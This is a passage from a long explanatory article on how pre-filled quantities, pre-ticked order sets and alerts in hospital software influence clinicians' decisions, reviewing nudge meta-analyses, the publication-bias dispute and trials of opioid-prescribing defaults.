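# Algorithmic Recommendations as Defaults in Clinical and Professional Work

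## What a default is and why following one is not the same as trusting it

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays entered, if the user does nothing to change it. Doctors, judges and other professionals use software full of defaults. For example, a surgeon sending a patient home after a hernia repair might open the discharge prescription, pick an opioid painkiller, and find 30 already entered in the quantity box. Twelve tablets would probably be enough. The surgeon can change the quantity to 12 in a few seconds, but if the surgeon signs without changing it, the patient goes home with 30.

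That screen illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The software *auto-populated* the box, meaning it filled in a value before the surgeon had entered anything. Signing for 30 is *compliance*, meaning the final decision matches the software's value, and typing 12 is an *override*. Both words describe what happened to the number, not the surgeon's reasons for keeping or changing it.

Lower down, the same prescription has a tick box for a laxative. In an *opt-out* design, the box is already ticked, and the patient gets the laxative unless the surgeon unticks it. In an *opt-in* design, the box starts empty, and the surgeon has to tick it for the patient to get the laxative. A hospital that wants no default can require an *active choice* by leaving the quantity blank and blocking the signature until the surgeon enters a number. Hospitals often bundle lines like these into an *order set*,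 a template of tests, drugs and other orders for one clinical situation, with some lines already ticked.

The 30 in the box may have been chosen with little thought, perhaps because it is the manufacturer's pack size or because a committee settled on it ten years ago. *Decision support*, by contrast, is software that gives a professional a prediction, warning or recommendation about a case. A prediction is about what is likely (this patient will need few tablets), and a recommendation is about what to do (prescribe 12). Decision support and defaults overlap, but either can occur without the other. A program can print "12 tablets suggested" beside an empty box, which is a recommendation with no default, and an order set can include a pre-ticked blood test that nobody recommended for this patient.

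Some designs called defaults are not defaults. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in the supplement to *RCTs to Scale*, require that a default change "which outcome happens automatically if an individual remains passive". Their example of a design that fails this test is a "default" appointment for a flu shot, since a person who does nothing still ends up unvaccinated. The surgeon's case is less clear-cut, because the pharmacy dispenses nothing until the surgeon signs. But the surgeon must sign for any quantity, and the 30 stays in the box unless the surgeon changes it, so the 30 is a default.

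### Three channels, and trust in accuracy

Psychologists commonly explain the influence of defaults by effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call these ease, endorsement and endowment, drawing on a framework that Dinner and colleagues published in 2011.

*Effort* is the time, clicks and thought needed to change the default. Overwriting a number takes little effort, but it takes more if the software then prompts the user for a reason or a second signature. Keeping the default can also take less thought, because a user who finds an option already selected may only check whether it is acceptable and never compare it with the others.

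*Implied endorsement* is the inference that whoever set the default thinks it is the right choice. The surgeon sees the default of 30 and assumes that the pharmacy department had good reasons for choosing it.

*Reference dependence* means judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here is the option already entered. If the screen starts at 30 tablets, a prescription for 12 looks like taking 18 away from someone in pain. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so prescribing 12 can feel worse than it would if the box had started blank.

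*Trust in accuracy*, the belief that the tool's output is likely to be correct for this case, differs from all of these. A surgeon who is certain that 30 is too many may still leave it, because changing it means reopening a form at the end of a long shift. Avoiding that effort requires no opinion of the tool. Neither does reference dependence, since an arbitrary number can serve as a starting point.

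Implied endorsement is harder to distinguish from trust in accuracy, because both are beliefs that favour the default. Endorsement is a belief about the people who set the option and what they wanted, usually for patients in general, while trust in accuracy is a belief that the output fits the patient in front of the surgeon. A doctor may think a dosing program calculates perfectly but still suspect that the hospital chose its settings to save money. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

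The difference between following a default and trusting it matters most when the default is wrong. Keeping a wrong default may produce an error of commission, such as giving a drug the patient should not have, or of omission, such as failing to order a scan the patient needs. Researchers use the term *automation bias* when people follow automated output instead of checking for themselves, including when the output is wrong. A hospital that finds such errors in its records may conclude that its doctors trust the software too much. That may be true, but the records can look the same when doctors keep a default because the form is tedious.

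### A simple rule for overriding

One inequality helps to keep these influences in order. A professional overrides when

*G > E + R*

where *G* is the expected gain from choosing the alternative over the default, given everything the professional believes; *E* is the effort cost of making the change; and *R* is the penalty felt for departing from the reference point. Implied endorsement and trust in accuracy both work inside *G*, by changing what the professional believes about the two options. Effort and reference dependence sit on the other side as costs, and can hold a default in place when beliefs count against it.

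Here is the surgeon's decision with invented numbers. Suppose that switching from 30 tablets to 12 is worth 10 points if 12 is the better quantity for this patient, and costs 10 points if 30 is. Write *p* for the surgeon's probability that 12 is better. Then

*G* = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

The surgeon would put *p* at 0.75 from the chart alone, which makes the switch worth 5 points. Then the surgeon sees the 30, supposes that somebody had a reason for it, and lowers *p* to 0.65, which makes the switch worth 3 points. Retyping the number and entering a justification subtracts 2 points, and the discomfort of giving less than the standard amount subtracts another 2. Switching would now lose a point overall, so the surgeon signs for 30, while still thinking it 65% likely that 12 would have been better. With these deductions, the surgeon needs to be more than 70% sure before changing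 the number, rather than more than 50%.

Small changes to the screen reverse the result. If the software stops asking for a justification and the effort of departing from the default falls to zero, the gain of 3 exceeds the remaining penalty of 2, and the surgeon types 12. The surgeon also types 12 if the box starts blank. There is then no default to read as advice or depart from, and 12 takes no longer to type than 30, so the surgeon goes by the original 0.75.

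Suppose a colleague has a program that estimates each patient's need from the notes and has entered 30. The colleague thinks highly of the program and puts *p* at 0.40. The expected gain from switching is then minus 2, so the colleague keeps the 30 however easy it is to change. Both surgeons have signed for 30 and count as compliant, but only the colleague agrees with the number. A compliance rate therefore does not measure trust. Making overrides effortless would reveal this difference, but it would not separate endorsement from trust in accuracy, since both act through *p*. To separate those, an experimenter has to vary what people know about who set the default or how often the tool is right.

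The rule is only an organising device. It assumes that the surgeon compares two options, but a surgeon in a hurry may not look at the box at all. It also treats reference dependence as a fixed penalty, whereas in formal models the recommendation changes how heavily each possible outcome weighs. The rule does suggest that defaults will be strong where people see little difference between the options, because even a small disadvantage to switching is then enough to keep them on the default. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the 2019 researchers' popular account of their work, offers a similar guess: few people care much which search engine they use, so the one that comes with the browser tends to stay.

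### How strong defaults are in general

The guess came from the broadest summary of default experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2017 and found 58 usable datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total. The decisions ranged from organ donation and retirement saving to consumer purchases and medical care. Every study compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice.

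Pooling the results gave an effect of *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ from one another:

*d* = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation.

The effect size *d* puts studies that measured dollars and studies that counted signatures on the same scale. If amounts follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 means the average person in the opt-out group chooses a larger amount than about 75% of people in the opt-in group. In the studies with a yes-or-no answer, opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

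The meta-analysis's average effect is the difference between two opposite defaults, not between a default and a free choice. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003) that made both comparisons. About 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, and 79% agreed when they had to answer a neutral question, so the opt-out default added three percentage points over active choice. Because the meta-analysis left out comparisons with active choice, its average is little help in predicting what would happen if a hospital replaced a ticked box with a compulsory question.

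Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed to be smaller for environmental choices. The researchers detected no difference in effect between field and laboratory studies.

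Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether the three channels could explain the variation by having two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each channel. Designs that suggested an endorsement had larger effects, with *d* 0.32 higher for each extra point on a scale from 0 to 2. Effects were also larger, by 0.31, in designs where the default looked like the status quo, the researchers' marker for reference dependence, though that result weakened to *p* = 0.08 under a stricter calculation. The ratings for ease made no difference. Together, the ratings left most of the variation unexplained.

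The researchers call this partial support for the three channels, but the support is thin because the coders judged designs on paper and nobody asked the original participants what they thought or felt. The null result for ease is the weakest part, because the experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. Real institutions vary this a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. A 2023 analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, pooled 14 default effects and found a similar size (*d* = 0.58, with a wide interval from 0.17 to 1.00), but it classified defaults under effort from the outset. The 2019 coders also did not rate trust in the default's accuracy, so the 2019 meta-analysis cannot show how much of the effect came from people thinking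 the default was correct.

### The dispute over publication bias

All these averages come mostly from published studies, and journals prefer positive results. If experiments that find no effect go unpublished, the average of the rest is too high. This problem led to a public argument about nudges, which are interventions that steer choices without forbidding anything or changing the price. Defaults are one kind of nudge, as are reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with the neighbours.

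Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. For defaults, the average was 0.62. They also found signs of publication bias, which they considered moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging over several statistical models of publication bias. They judged the bias severe, and the estimated overall effect fell to 0.04.

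Maier and colleagues' finding on defaults was less definite than their title. They estimated the effect of defaults only as part of a group of "structure" interventions, which also includes changes to the range of options on offer. The adjusted average effect for this group was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When the team kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds moved to about three to one in favour of an effect. For nudges that only supply information, the evidence strongly favoured an average effect of zero.

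In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges but made an exception for defaults. They cited the 2019 meta-analysis for that exception, so it adds no independent evidence.

Critics have since attacked the near-zero averages too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive, and that the correction models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects. A curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did a little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. This is a sound objection to the claim that nudges do nothing, but the replacement figures need care.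 The average of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model, covers only true effects in the intended direction, and these would have a positive average even if the full bell curve were centred on zero.

Evidence from outside the journals avoids the problem of missing studies. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for government agencies. Their analysis covers 126 trials and 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of journal articles. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, though in their 2020 working paper they had said that selective publication could account for all of it.

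Only one of the units' trials changed a default, though, and the main analysis excludes it. DellaVigna and Linos explain that institutional constraints largely prevented the units from changing defaults, which tend to have larger effects. The 1.4 points are a fair estimate for letters and emails, but it would be a mistake to apply them to a pre-filled prescription.

Larger syntheses have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges and found an average effect of 0.27, which dropped to roughly zero after a correction for small studies. The group containing defaults had the largest uncorrected estimate, 0.40, but the difference from other nudges was not statistically reliable. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025)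 covered a wider range of interventions, including financial incentives. Its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after adjustment, which is small but clearly above zero.

Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for publication bias in studies of defaults. One method suggested that eight studies were missing and that adding them would raise the average effect to 0.80. If anything, then, large effects were missing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if researchers were leaving failures unpublished. The researchers advise caution, because such tests become unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

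Preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, are a better guide, but there are few of them. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated two classic experiments in *Defaults versus framing*. The organ-donation default worked again, but the default about consenting to health surveys did not, even when the team rebuilt that experiment around organ donation. They conclude that default effects depend on framing and context. A default that works well on one form may therefore have no effect on a similar one, so the 0.68 is a poor predictor of a default's effect on any particular screen.

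## Pre-ticked orders and pre-filled quantities in hospital software

A hospital can measure how much a default matters by changing it and tracking the effect on orders. This takes little work, because the software already logs every order and a technician can alter a setting overnight. Hospitals have mostly tested two kinds of default, which are whether the box beside an order is already ticked and what number is already entered in a quantity box.

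A tick box allows only two outcomes, so researchers measure the default's effect by comparing the share of patients who get the order when the box starts ticked with the share who get it when the box starts empty. If 70% of patients get a blood test when the box starts ticked and 20% get it when the box starts empty, the default's effect is 50 percentage points.

With a quantity box, researchers can count the prescriptions that match the default exactly, but this misses a surgeon who sees 30, thinks 12 would do, and settles on 20. The slope captures partial shifts like this one:

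*slope* = change in the average quantity prescribed / change in the default quantity.

A slope of 1 would mean that the average prescription grows by one tablet for every tablet added to the default, and a slope of 0 would mean that the default has no effect. Slopes can't be converted into percentage points, so it makes little sense to ask whether tick boxes are "stronger" than pre-filled numbers.

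### Tick boxes

Doctors often order telemetry, the remote monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm, for hospital patients who do not need it. At one large American teaching hospital, telemetry was pre-ticked in the admission order set for residents (doctors still in training) until the hospital unticked it in autumn 2017. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of such changes, that the share of patients with a telemetry order fell from 79.1% to 21.3%.

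An early analysis of the same change, *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*, covered the 60 days before and after it and found a similar drop, from 76% to 23%. It also followed two order sets that the hospital had left alone, one with telemetry ticked and one without. Telemetry orders from those two hardly changed. If the hospital's doctors had turned against telemetry for some other reason, orders should have fallen there too.

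*Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2015) describes an order set for platelet transfusions at Penn State's Hershey Medical Center. It included an optional platelet count afterwards to check whether the transfusion had worked. When the box for the count was unticked by default, doctors ordered it with 91 of 1,312 transfusions (7%). After the hospital pre-ticked the box, they ordered it with 746 of 1,256 (59.4%). About three months later the hospital unticked it again, and the rate fell to 54 of 717 (7.5%). This return to roughly the original rate is strong evidence that the default caused the rise, and it suggests that three months of routine testing left no lasting habit.

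The hospital had no guideline for or against the test, and its recommendations did not change during the study. It stopped pre-ticking the test because clinicians complained. The extra counts meant drawing more blood through central lines, the tubes that run into a large vein, and the clinicians feared this would cause infections, especially in cancer patients. Any doctor could have unticked the box for a patient at risk, but the clinicians who objected may not have been those placing the orders, since trainees entered most of the hospital's orders for blood products.

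The hospital made the same change for the haematocrit, a measure of red cells in the blood, after red cell transfusions. That box stayed ticked, and the share of transfusions with an order for the test rose from 8.3% to 57.5%. In both cases Olson and colleagues counted only tests ordered through the order set within five minutes of the transfusion. If some doctors had been ordering the test separately before the change, testing rose by less than the counted orders did.

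The Hospitalist's *Change to EHR can increase use of generic drugs* (2016) reports that software at the University of Pennsylvania began switching prescriptions to generics where they existed, and a doctor who wanted the brand had to tick a box labelled "dispense as written". Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* instead describes a list that showed only generics until the doctor asked for the rest, which is closer to the design in an earlier Penn study. In both versions, prescribing the brand took an extra step. The rate had been steady before the change, and the increase had lasted when the hospital system checked two and a half years later.

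An intensive care unit in Bristol, England, added an antiseptic mouthwash to its prescribing template as an automatic order, and the share of patients prescribed it rose from 55.3% to 90.4%, according to Raban and colleagues. The unit also removed hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid for raising blood volume, from the template's list of fluids. Bourdeaux, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Using 'nudge' principles for order set design*, compared 2,177 patients before the removal with 4,022 after it. The share receiving starch fell from 54.1% to 3.1%, and the average volume per patient fell from 630 mL to 20 mL.

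Strictly, the starch result reflects a change in effort rather than a change in default, although it often appears in discussions of defaults. Starch had been on a menu of several fluids but was not pre-selected, and removing it meant that doctors had to look for it elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, add that the unit's clinicians had already intended to use less starch. The menu may have sustained a practice they wanted to drop, and a hospital whose doctors preferred starch might have seen a much smaller fall in use.

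Percentage points can mislead when most patients already get the order. An order set for children with asthma, also in the review by Raban and colleagues, shows the problem. After the hospital made both items defaults, orders for a breathing test called peak flow rose by 37 points, from 18.8% to 55.9%, while orders to weigh the child on admission rose by only 16, from 79.2% to 94.8%. But weighing had little room to rise. A fairer comparison divides the increase by the room available:

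*gap closed* = (share with default − share without) / (100% − share without).

If pre-ticking a box never causes a doctor to drop an order, this is the proportion of patients who get the order because of the default, among those who would otherwise have gone without it. By this measure, the default had a larger effect on weighing (75%) than on peak flow (46%).

| Order | Without default | With default | Difference (points) | Gap closed | Source |
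|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count after transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% | 52 | 56% | Olson and colleagues |
| Haematocrit after transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% | 49 | 54% | Olson and colleagues |
| Peak flow in asthma | 18.8% | 55.9% | 37 | 46% | Raban and colleagues |
| Telemetry on admission | 21.3% | 79.1% | 58 | 73% | Raban and colleagues |
| Antiseptic mouthwash | 55.3% | 90.4% | 35 | 79% | Raban and colleagues |
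| Generic drug | 75% | 98% | 23 | 92% | The Hospitalist |
| Weight on admission | 79.2% | 94.8% | 16 | 75% | Raban and colleagues |

The generic-drug default had one of the smallest effects in percentage points but closed the largest share of the gap, probably because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand and few doctors have a reason to insist on the brand. At the other end of the range, doctors at Hershey still unticked the platelet count for about four patients in ten. Most of these effects exceed the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across all kinds of yes-or-no decisions, but hospitals tend to publish the changes that worked, so these results may overstate the typical effect.

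### Pre-filled quantities

The most informative study of a pre-filled number ran from November 2016 to July 2017 in two California emergency departments, one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center and the other at Highland Hospital, a trauma centre in Oakland. Juan Carlos Montoy of UCSF led the study, and George (2020) reports on it in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*. Before the study, when a clinician prescribed a common opioid such as oxycodone, the software automatically entered 20 tablets at UCSF and 12 at Highland.

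Over 20 weeks, Montoy's team changed the pre-filled quantity for opioid prescriptions at random every four weeks. It tried defaults of 5, 10 and 15 tablets, and a blank box in which prescribers had to enter a number. During the study, 104 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions.

For each extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.22. For a change from 5 to 15, this gives

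(15 − 5) × 0.19 = 1.9 tablets,

or between 1.5 and 2.2 using the ends of the interval. So adding ten tablets to the default adds about two to the average prescription, and over a hundred prescriptions that comes to 190 tablets.

ConsultantLive reports direct comparisons between settings that provide a check on this straight line. Clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 15, and 2.9 fewer than with a default of 20, almost exactly as the slope predicts. But they also prescribed 1.8 fewer with a default of 5 than with a default of 10, where the slope predicts only about 1. Moving from 5 to 10 apparently had as much effect as moving from 5 to 15, so the slope of 0.19 is an average over an uneven relationship.

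In one comparison, clinicians unexpectedly prescribed 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. Twelve was Highland's old setting, so this may reflect a difference between the hospitals more than between the defaults.

A slope of 0.19 could mean that a fifth of clinicians accept whatever number appears while the rest ignore it, or that every clinician starts from the default and adjusts most of the way towards a preferred quantity. These cases call for different remedies, but an average is not enough to tell them apart.

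The study's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, describes a block-randomised design, in which the researchers assigned settings to blocks of time rather than to individual clinicians. Because there were so few blocks, an unusual month at one hospital could affect the result more than it would in a trial that randomised each prescription.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in the Bronx that assigned defaults to whole clinics. The Montefiore health system sorted 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments into pairs and randomly gave half of the 36 sites a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions. The other half kept their old settings, usually 30 tablets or blank. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

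At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the control sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, at a time when American doctors were cutting back on opioids anyway. After adjusting for the change at the control sites and for differences in sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points. That is less than half the 16-point rise seen in a simple before-and-after comparison of the sites with the new default.

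They also estimate that the default reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. This estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment, because the raw average fell by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the new default and by 10.4 at the control sites. Some very large prescriptions inflate the raw averages. The medians fit the estimate better, falling from 15 to 10 tablets with the new default and from 15 to 12 without it. If every old default had been 30, a fall of 2.1 tablets would imply a slope of about 0.1, roughly half of Montoy's. The blank settings make that comparison rough.

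A default quantity can become more common without detectably changing the average prescription. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, studied two emergency departments that replaced a blank box with a default of 10 tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, from 20.6% to 43.3%, and prescriptions for 20 became less common, but the average number of tablets did not detectably change. A default of 10 can lead one doctor to prescribe 10 instead of 15 and another to prescribe 10 instead of 6, and a hospital that wants to reduce the total supply benefits only from the first change.

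The largest shift in quantities comes from *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022), which used the same two numbers as the hernia example. The team lowered the default from 30 doses to 12 for patients aged 12 to 25 who were having their tonsils out at the University of Michigan. They chose 12 based on how many doses earlier patients had reported using. The median was 6.5, and three quarters of those patients had used about 14 or fewer.

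The head of the paediatric service emailed colleagues that the order set was changing, but deliberately did not say how. Before the change, 1 of 70 patients received a prescription for 12 doses, and afterwards 27 of 61 did. Relative to a general ear, nose and throat service whose settings stayed the same, the share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45.5 percentage points (interval 32.2 to 58.8), and the average number of doses fell by 29.2% (interval 11.8% to 43.2%).

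Surgeons had been prescribing 22.3 doses on average, so they were not simply accepting the old default of 30. After the default was cut by 18 doses, the average fell by about 6, to 16.1. That is roughly a third of a dose for each dose cut from the default, before allowing for a smaller fall in the comparison group. Perhaps the effect was larger than in the emergency departments because tonsillectomy patients are more alike than emergency patients, so one number suits more of them.

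After the change, surgeons used the order set for 52 of the 61 patients, and just over half of those 52 got 12 doses. None of the nine patients whose surgeons prescribed another way got 12 doses, which is limited evidence that the order set affected how much surgeons prescribed. The comparison group is less useful because over 90% of its patients were adults, while over 90% of the patients whose default changed were under 18.

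Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, report on a Memphis emergency department whose software had for years pre-filled 20 tablets for its most common opioid before the department switched to active choice. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, and the median from 20 to 12. Emergency doctors at every level and senior surgeons prescribed about five fewer tablets, but surgical residents' prescribing hardly changed.

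The residents may have learned to regard 20 as the normal amount while it was on the screen. Lord and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back. The study was published in May 2026, but it had no comparison hospital, and its prescriptions date from 2017 and 2018, when opioid prescribing was under national scrutiny. Lord and colleagues also cite two studies in which removing a default had minimal effect, and suggest this was because the old default in those hospitals, 15 tablets, was already low.

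### Errors of commission and omission

Order counts cannot show whether a default made care better or worse for a given patient. To study that, Ansher, Ariely and colleagues (2014), in *Better Medicine by Default*, asked 45 medical residents to complete an order set for each of three case studies. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to an opt-in version, in which every possible order was visible but unticked, or an opt-out version, in which every order was ticked, including ones the patient did not need.

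Residents with the opt-out lists ordered more than those with the opt-in lists. They made more errors of commission, by leaving unnecessary items ticked, but fewer errors of omission. Neither version was safer in general. A hospital that switches a whole list from one to the other should expect fewer unnecessary tests but more missing ones, or the reverse. It can limit the harm by pre-ticking only some of the boxes.

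The effect seemed to be confined to less serious errors. According to the summary in the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Better Medicine by Default*, the residents overrode wrong defaults when a mistake could have had extreme consequences, but often left them in place when little was at stake. This fits the override rule, which predicts that people are most likely to keep a default when they see little difference between the options.

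With 45 residents and three cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on serious errors, so it is weak evidence that doctors reliably catch dangerous defaults. The residents also knew they were working on case studies and had no patients waiting. Small errors also add up when a hospital uses an order set thousands of times a year.

### Effects on patients

Few of these studies followed patients after the order. Montoy's team did not look at undertreated pain or return visits, and Olson and colleagues did not report whether the extra platelet counts led to better treatment or to the infections that clinicians feared.

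The tonsillectomy study went furthest by surveying patients for two weeks after surgery. Chua and colleagues found no significant change in satisfaction with pain control, and nearly three quarters of the patients with the lower default still had doses left over. The estimated relative increase in refills was 22.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 45.5, so a large rise remains possible. Sleep also got somewhat worse, but this was one significant result among more than 20 outcomes, with no correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

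In the Bronx trial, patients at the sites with the new default were no more likely overall to return for more opioids, visit an emergency department or enter hospital within 30 days. Results differed for schedule II opioids, which are more tightly controlled and generally stronger. In an exploratory analysis, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher for patients taking these drugs than for those taking weaker opioids, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Bachhuber and colleagues had not expected the extra visits, and suggest that some patients may have come back because their pain was undertreated, in which case a single default of 10 was too low for some of the patients in most pain.

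Smaller prescriptions do not guarantee less waste. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a 2023 review, found that doses fell in six of eight studies of default quantities. One study asked patients about their tablets, and the proportion who used half or less of them did not change.

### Defaults compared with other nudges

Several reviews have compared defaults with other ways of influencing clinicians, and defaults do well in all of them. *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts*, by Last, Buttenheim and colleagues, counted how many nudges of each type significantly changed decisions in the intended direction. All six defaults did, compared with seven of nine nudges that prompted clinicians to make a choice, 14 of 22 that framed information (mostly by comparing clinicians with their peers), and none of the four that only provided information.

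Raban and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hospital review. All nine changes to defaults led to improvements, as did four of six attempts to make information more visible, but neither of the two reminders did. Wang and Groene (2020) also rank defaults and comparisons with peers among the most consistently effective methods in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. Only three of the 17 studies they reviewed named a theory of why the intervention should work, so this literature provides little evidence about the roles of effort, endorsement or reference dependence.

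These perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A count of successes treats a two-point change the same as a fifty-point one, and the reviews draw on some of the same studies. The definition of success is also generous. Raban and colleagues count the rise in platelet tests as an improvement, although no guideline called for the tests and the hospital reversed the change over fears of infection. They also count the 10-tablet default as an improvement, although it left the average prescription unchanged.

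Many of the studies also have weak designs. Of the 39 that Last and colleagues reviewed, 59% only compared results before and after a change, and one research team in one health system produced almost a third. Many also included some teaching, so the nudge may not explain the whole effect. The Bronx trial shows how much the lack of a control group can matter when practice is already changing. This is less of a concern for telemetry and platelet counts, where orders changed abruptly by more than 50 points and the researchers had either a comparison order set or a reversal.

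Newer work has not solved these problems. *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization*, from 2026, reports that median telemetry orders per resident fell from 23.5 to 10.5. But the hospital changed the ordering process, taught residents when telemetry is useful and gave them pocket reference cards in the same project, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the software.

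## Alerts, opt-out orders and questions that must be answered

Unlike an order set, which a doctor chooses to open, an alert appears automatically, usually because something in the patient's record matches a rule in the software. Hospitals tend to judge alerts by how often doctors follow them. This can be misleading because alerts also have defaults, and the default is not always what the alert recommends.

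For example, a hospital might want its doctors to prescribe more ibuprofen so that patients need fewer opioids. While a doctor enters admission orders for a patient with a broken ankle, an ordinary alert suggesting ibuprofen pops up. The doctor can close it with one click, but to follow the advice, the doctor has to choose the drug, enter a dose and sign the order. If the doctor closes the alert without reading it, the patient gets no ibuprofen, so the default works against the advice.

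With an opt-out alert, the ibuprofen order is already in the queue, and a doctor who objects has to cancel it. Otherwise, it goes to the pharmacy when the doctor signs the admission orders, and the patient gets ibuprofen even if the doctor signed without reading.

Active choice requires the doctor to answer a question. The screen shows "order ibuprofen" and "do not order ibuprofen", with neither selected, and the software blocks the admission until the doctor picks one. A hurried doctor can still click an answer without thinking.

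Suppose that going against a default costs 2 points of effort, in the same invented units as the hernia example, and that a required answer takes equal effort either way. The outcome then depends on how much good the doctor thinks ibuprofen would do:

| Doctor's estimate of the benefit | Ordinary warning | Required answer | Opt-out alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |
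| +1 point | None | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |
| −1 point | None | None | Ibuprofen |
| −3 points | None | None | None |

As the override rule predicts, the design decides the outcome only for doctors who see little difference between the options.

Closing an ordinary warning and cancelling an opt-out order both count as overrides, because both depart from the recommendation. But only cancelling the order changes the default, so a doctor who never reads the screen will override every ordinary warning and comply with every opt-out order.

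### Two painkiller trials at one hospital system

A group at UCSF tested almost exactly this choice in two trials, both published in 2023. Both trials concerned non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the family that includes ibuprofen, in the same admission order set. The earlier trial tested a required answer, and the later one compared a pre-ticked box with a required answer.

*A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier trial, which ran from November 2020 to August 2021 and randomly assigned 1,200 clinicians to one of two versions of the order set. One version required clinicians to order an NSAID or click to declare a contraindication, meaning a condition that makes the drug unsafe for the patient. The other showed the same options but let clinicians skip them. Clinicians ordered NSAIDs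 in 22% of admissions with each version.

Clinicians may have come to treat the required answer as a formality. In that group, 26% of admissions had a contraindication on record, so in at least 52% (100% − 22% − 26%) the clinician must have declared a contraindication that the researchers could not find. Some of those patients will have had reasons the researchers did not look for, such as heart disease. But the form had no option for a doctor who preferred not to prescribe an NSAID, and declaring a contraindication took one click and no explanation. The hospital later dropped the requirement to spare clinicians the extra work.

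*Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the later trial, which compared a pre-ticked box with the required answer. The trial ran from March 2022 to March 2023 and covered 9,595 admissions. Clinicians with the pre-ticked box ordered an NSAID in 43% of admissions, compared with 36% for clinicians who had to answer. The share of patients who received the drug differed less, at 34% and 30%.

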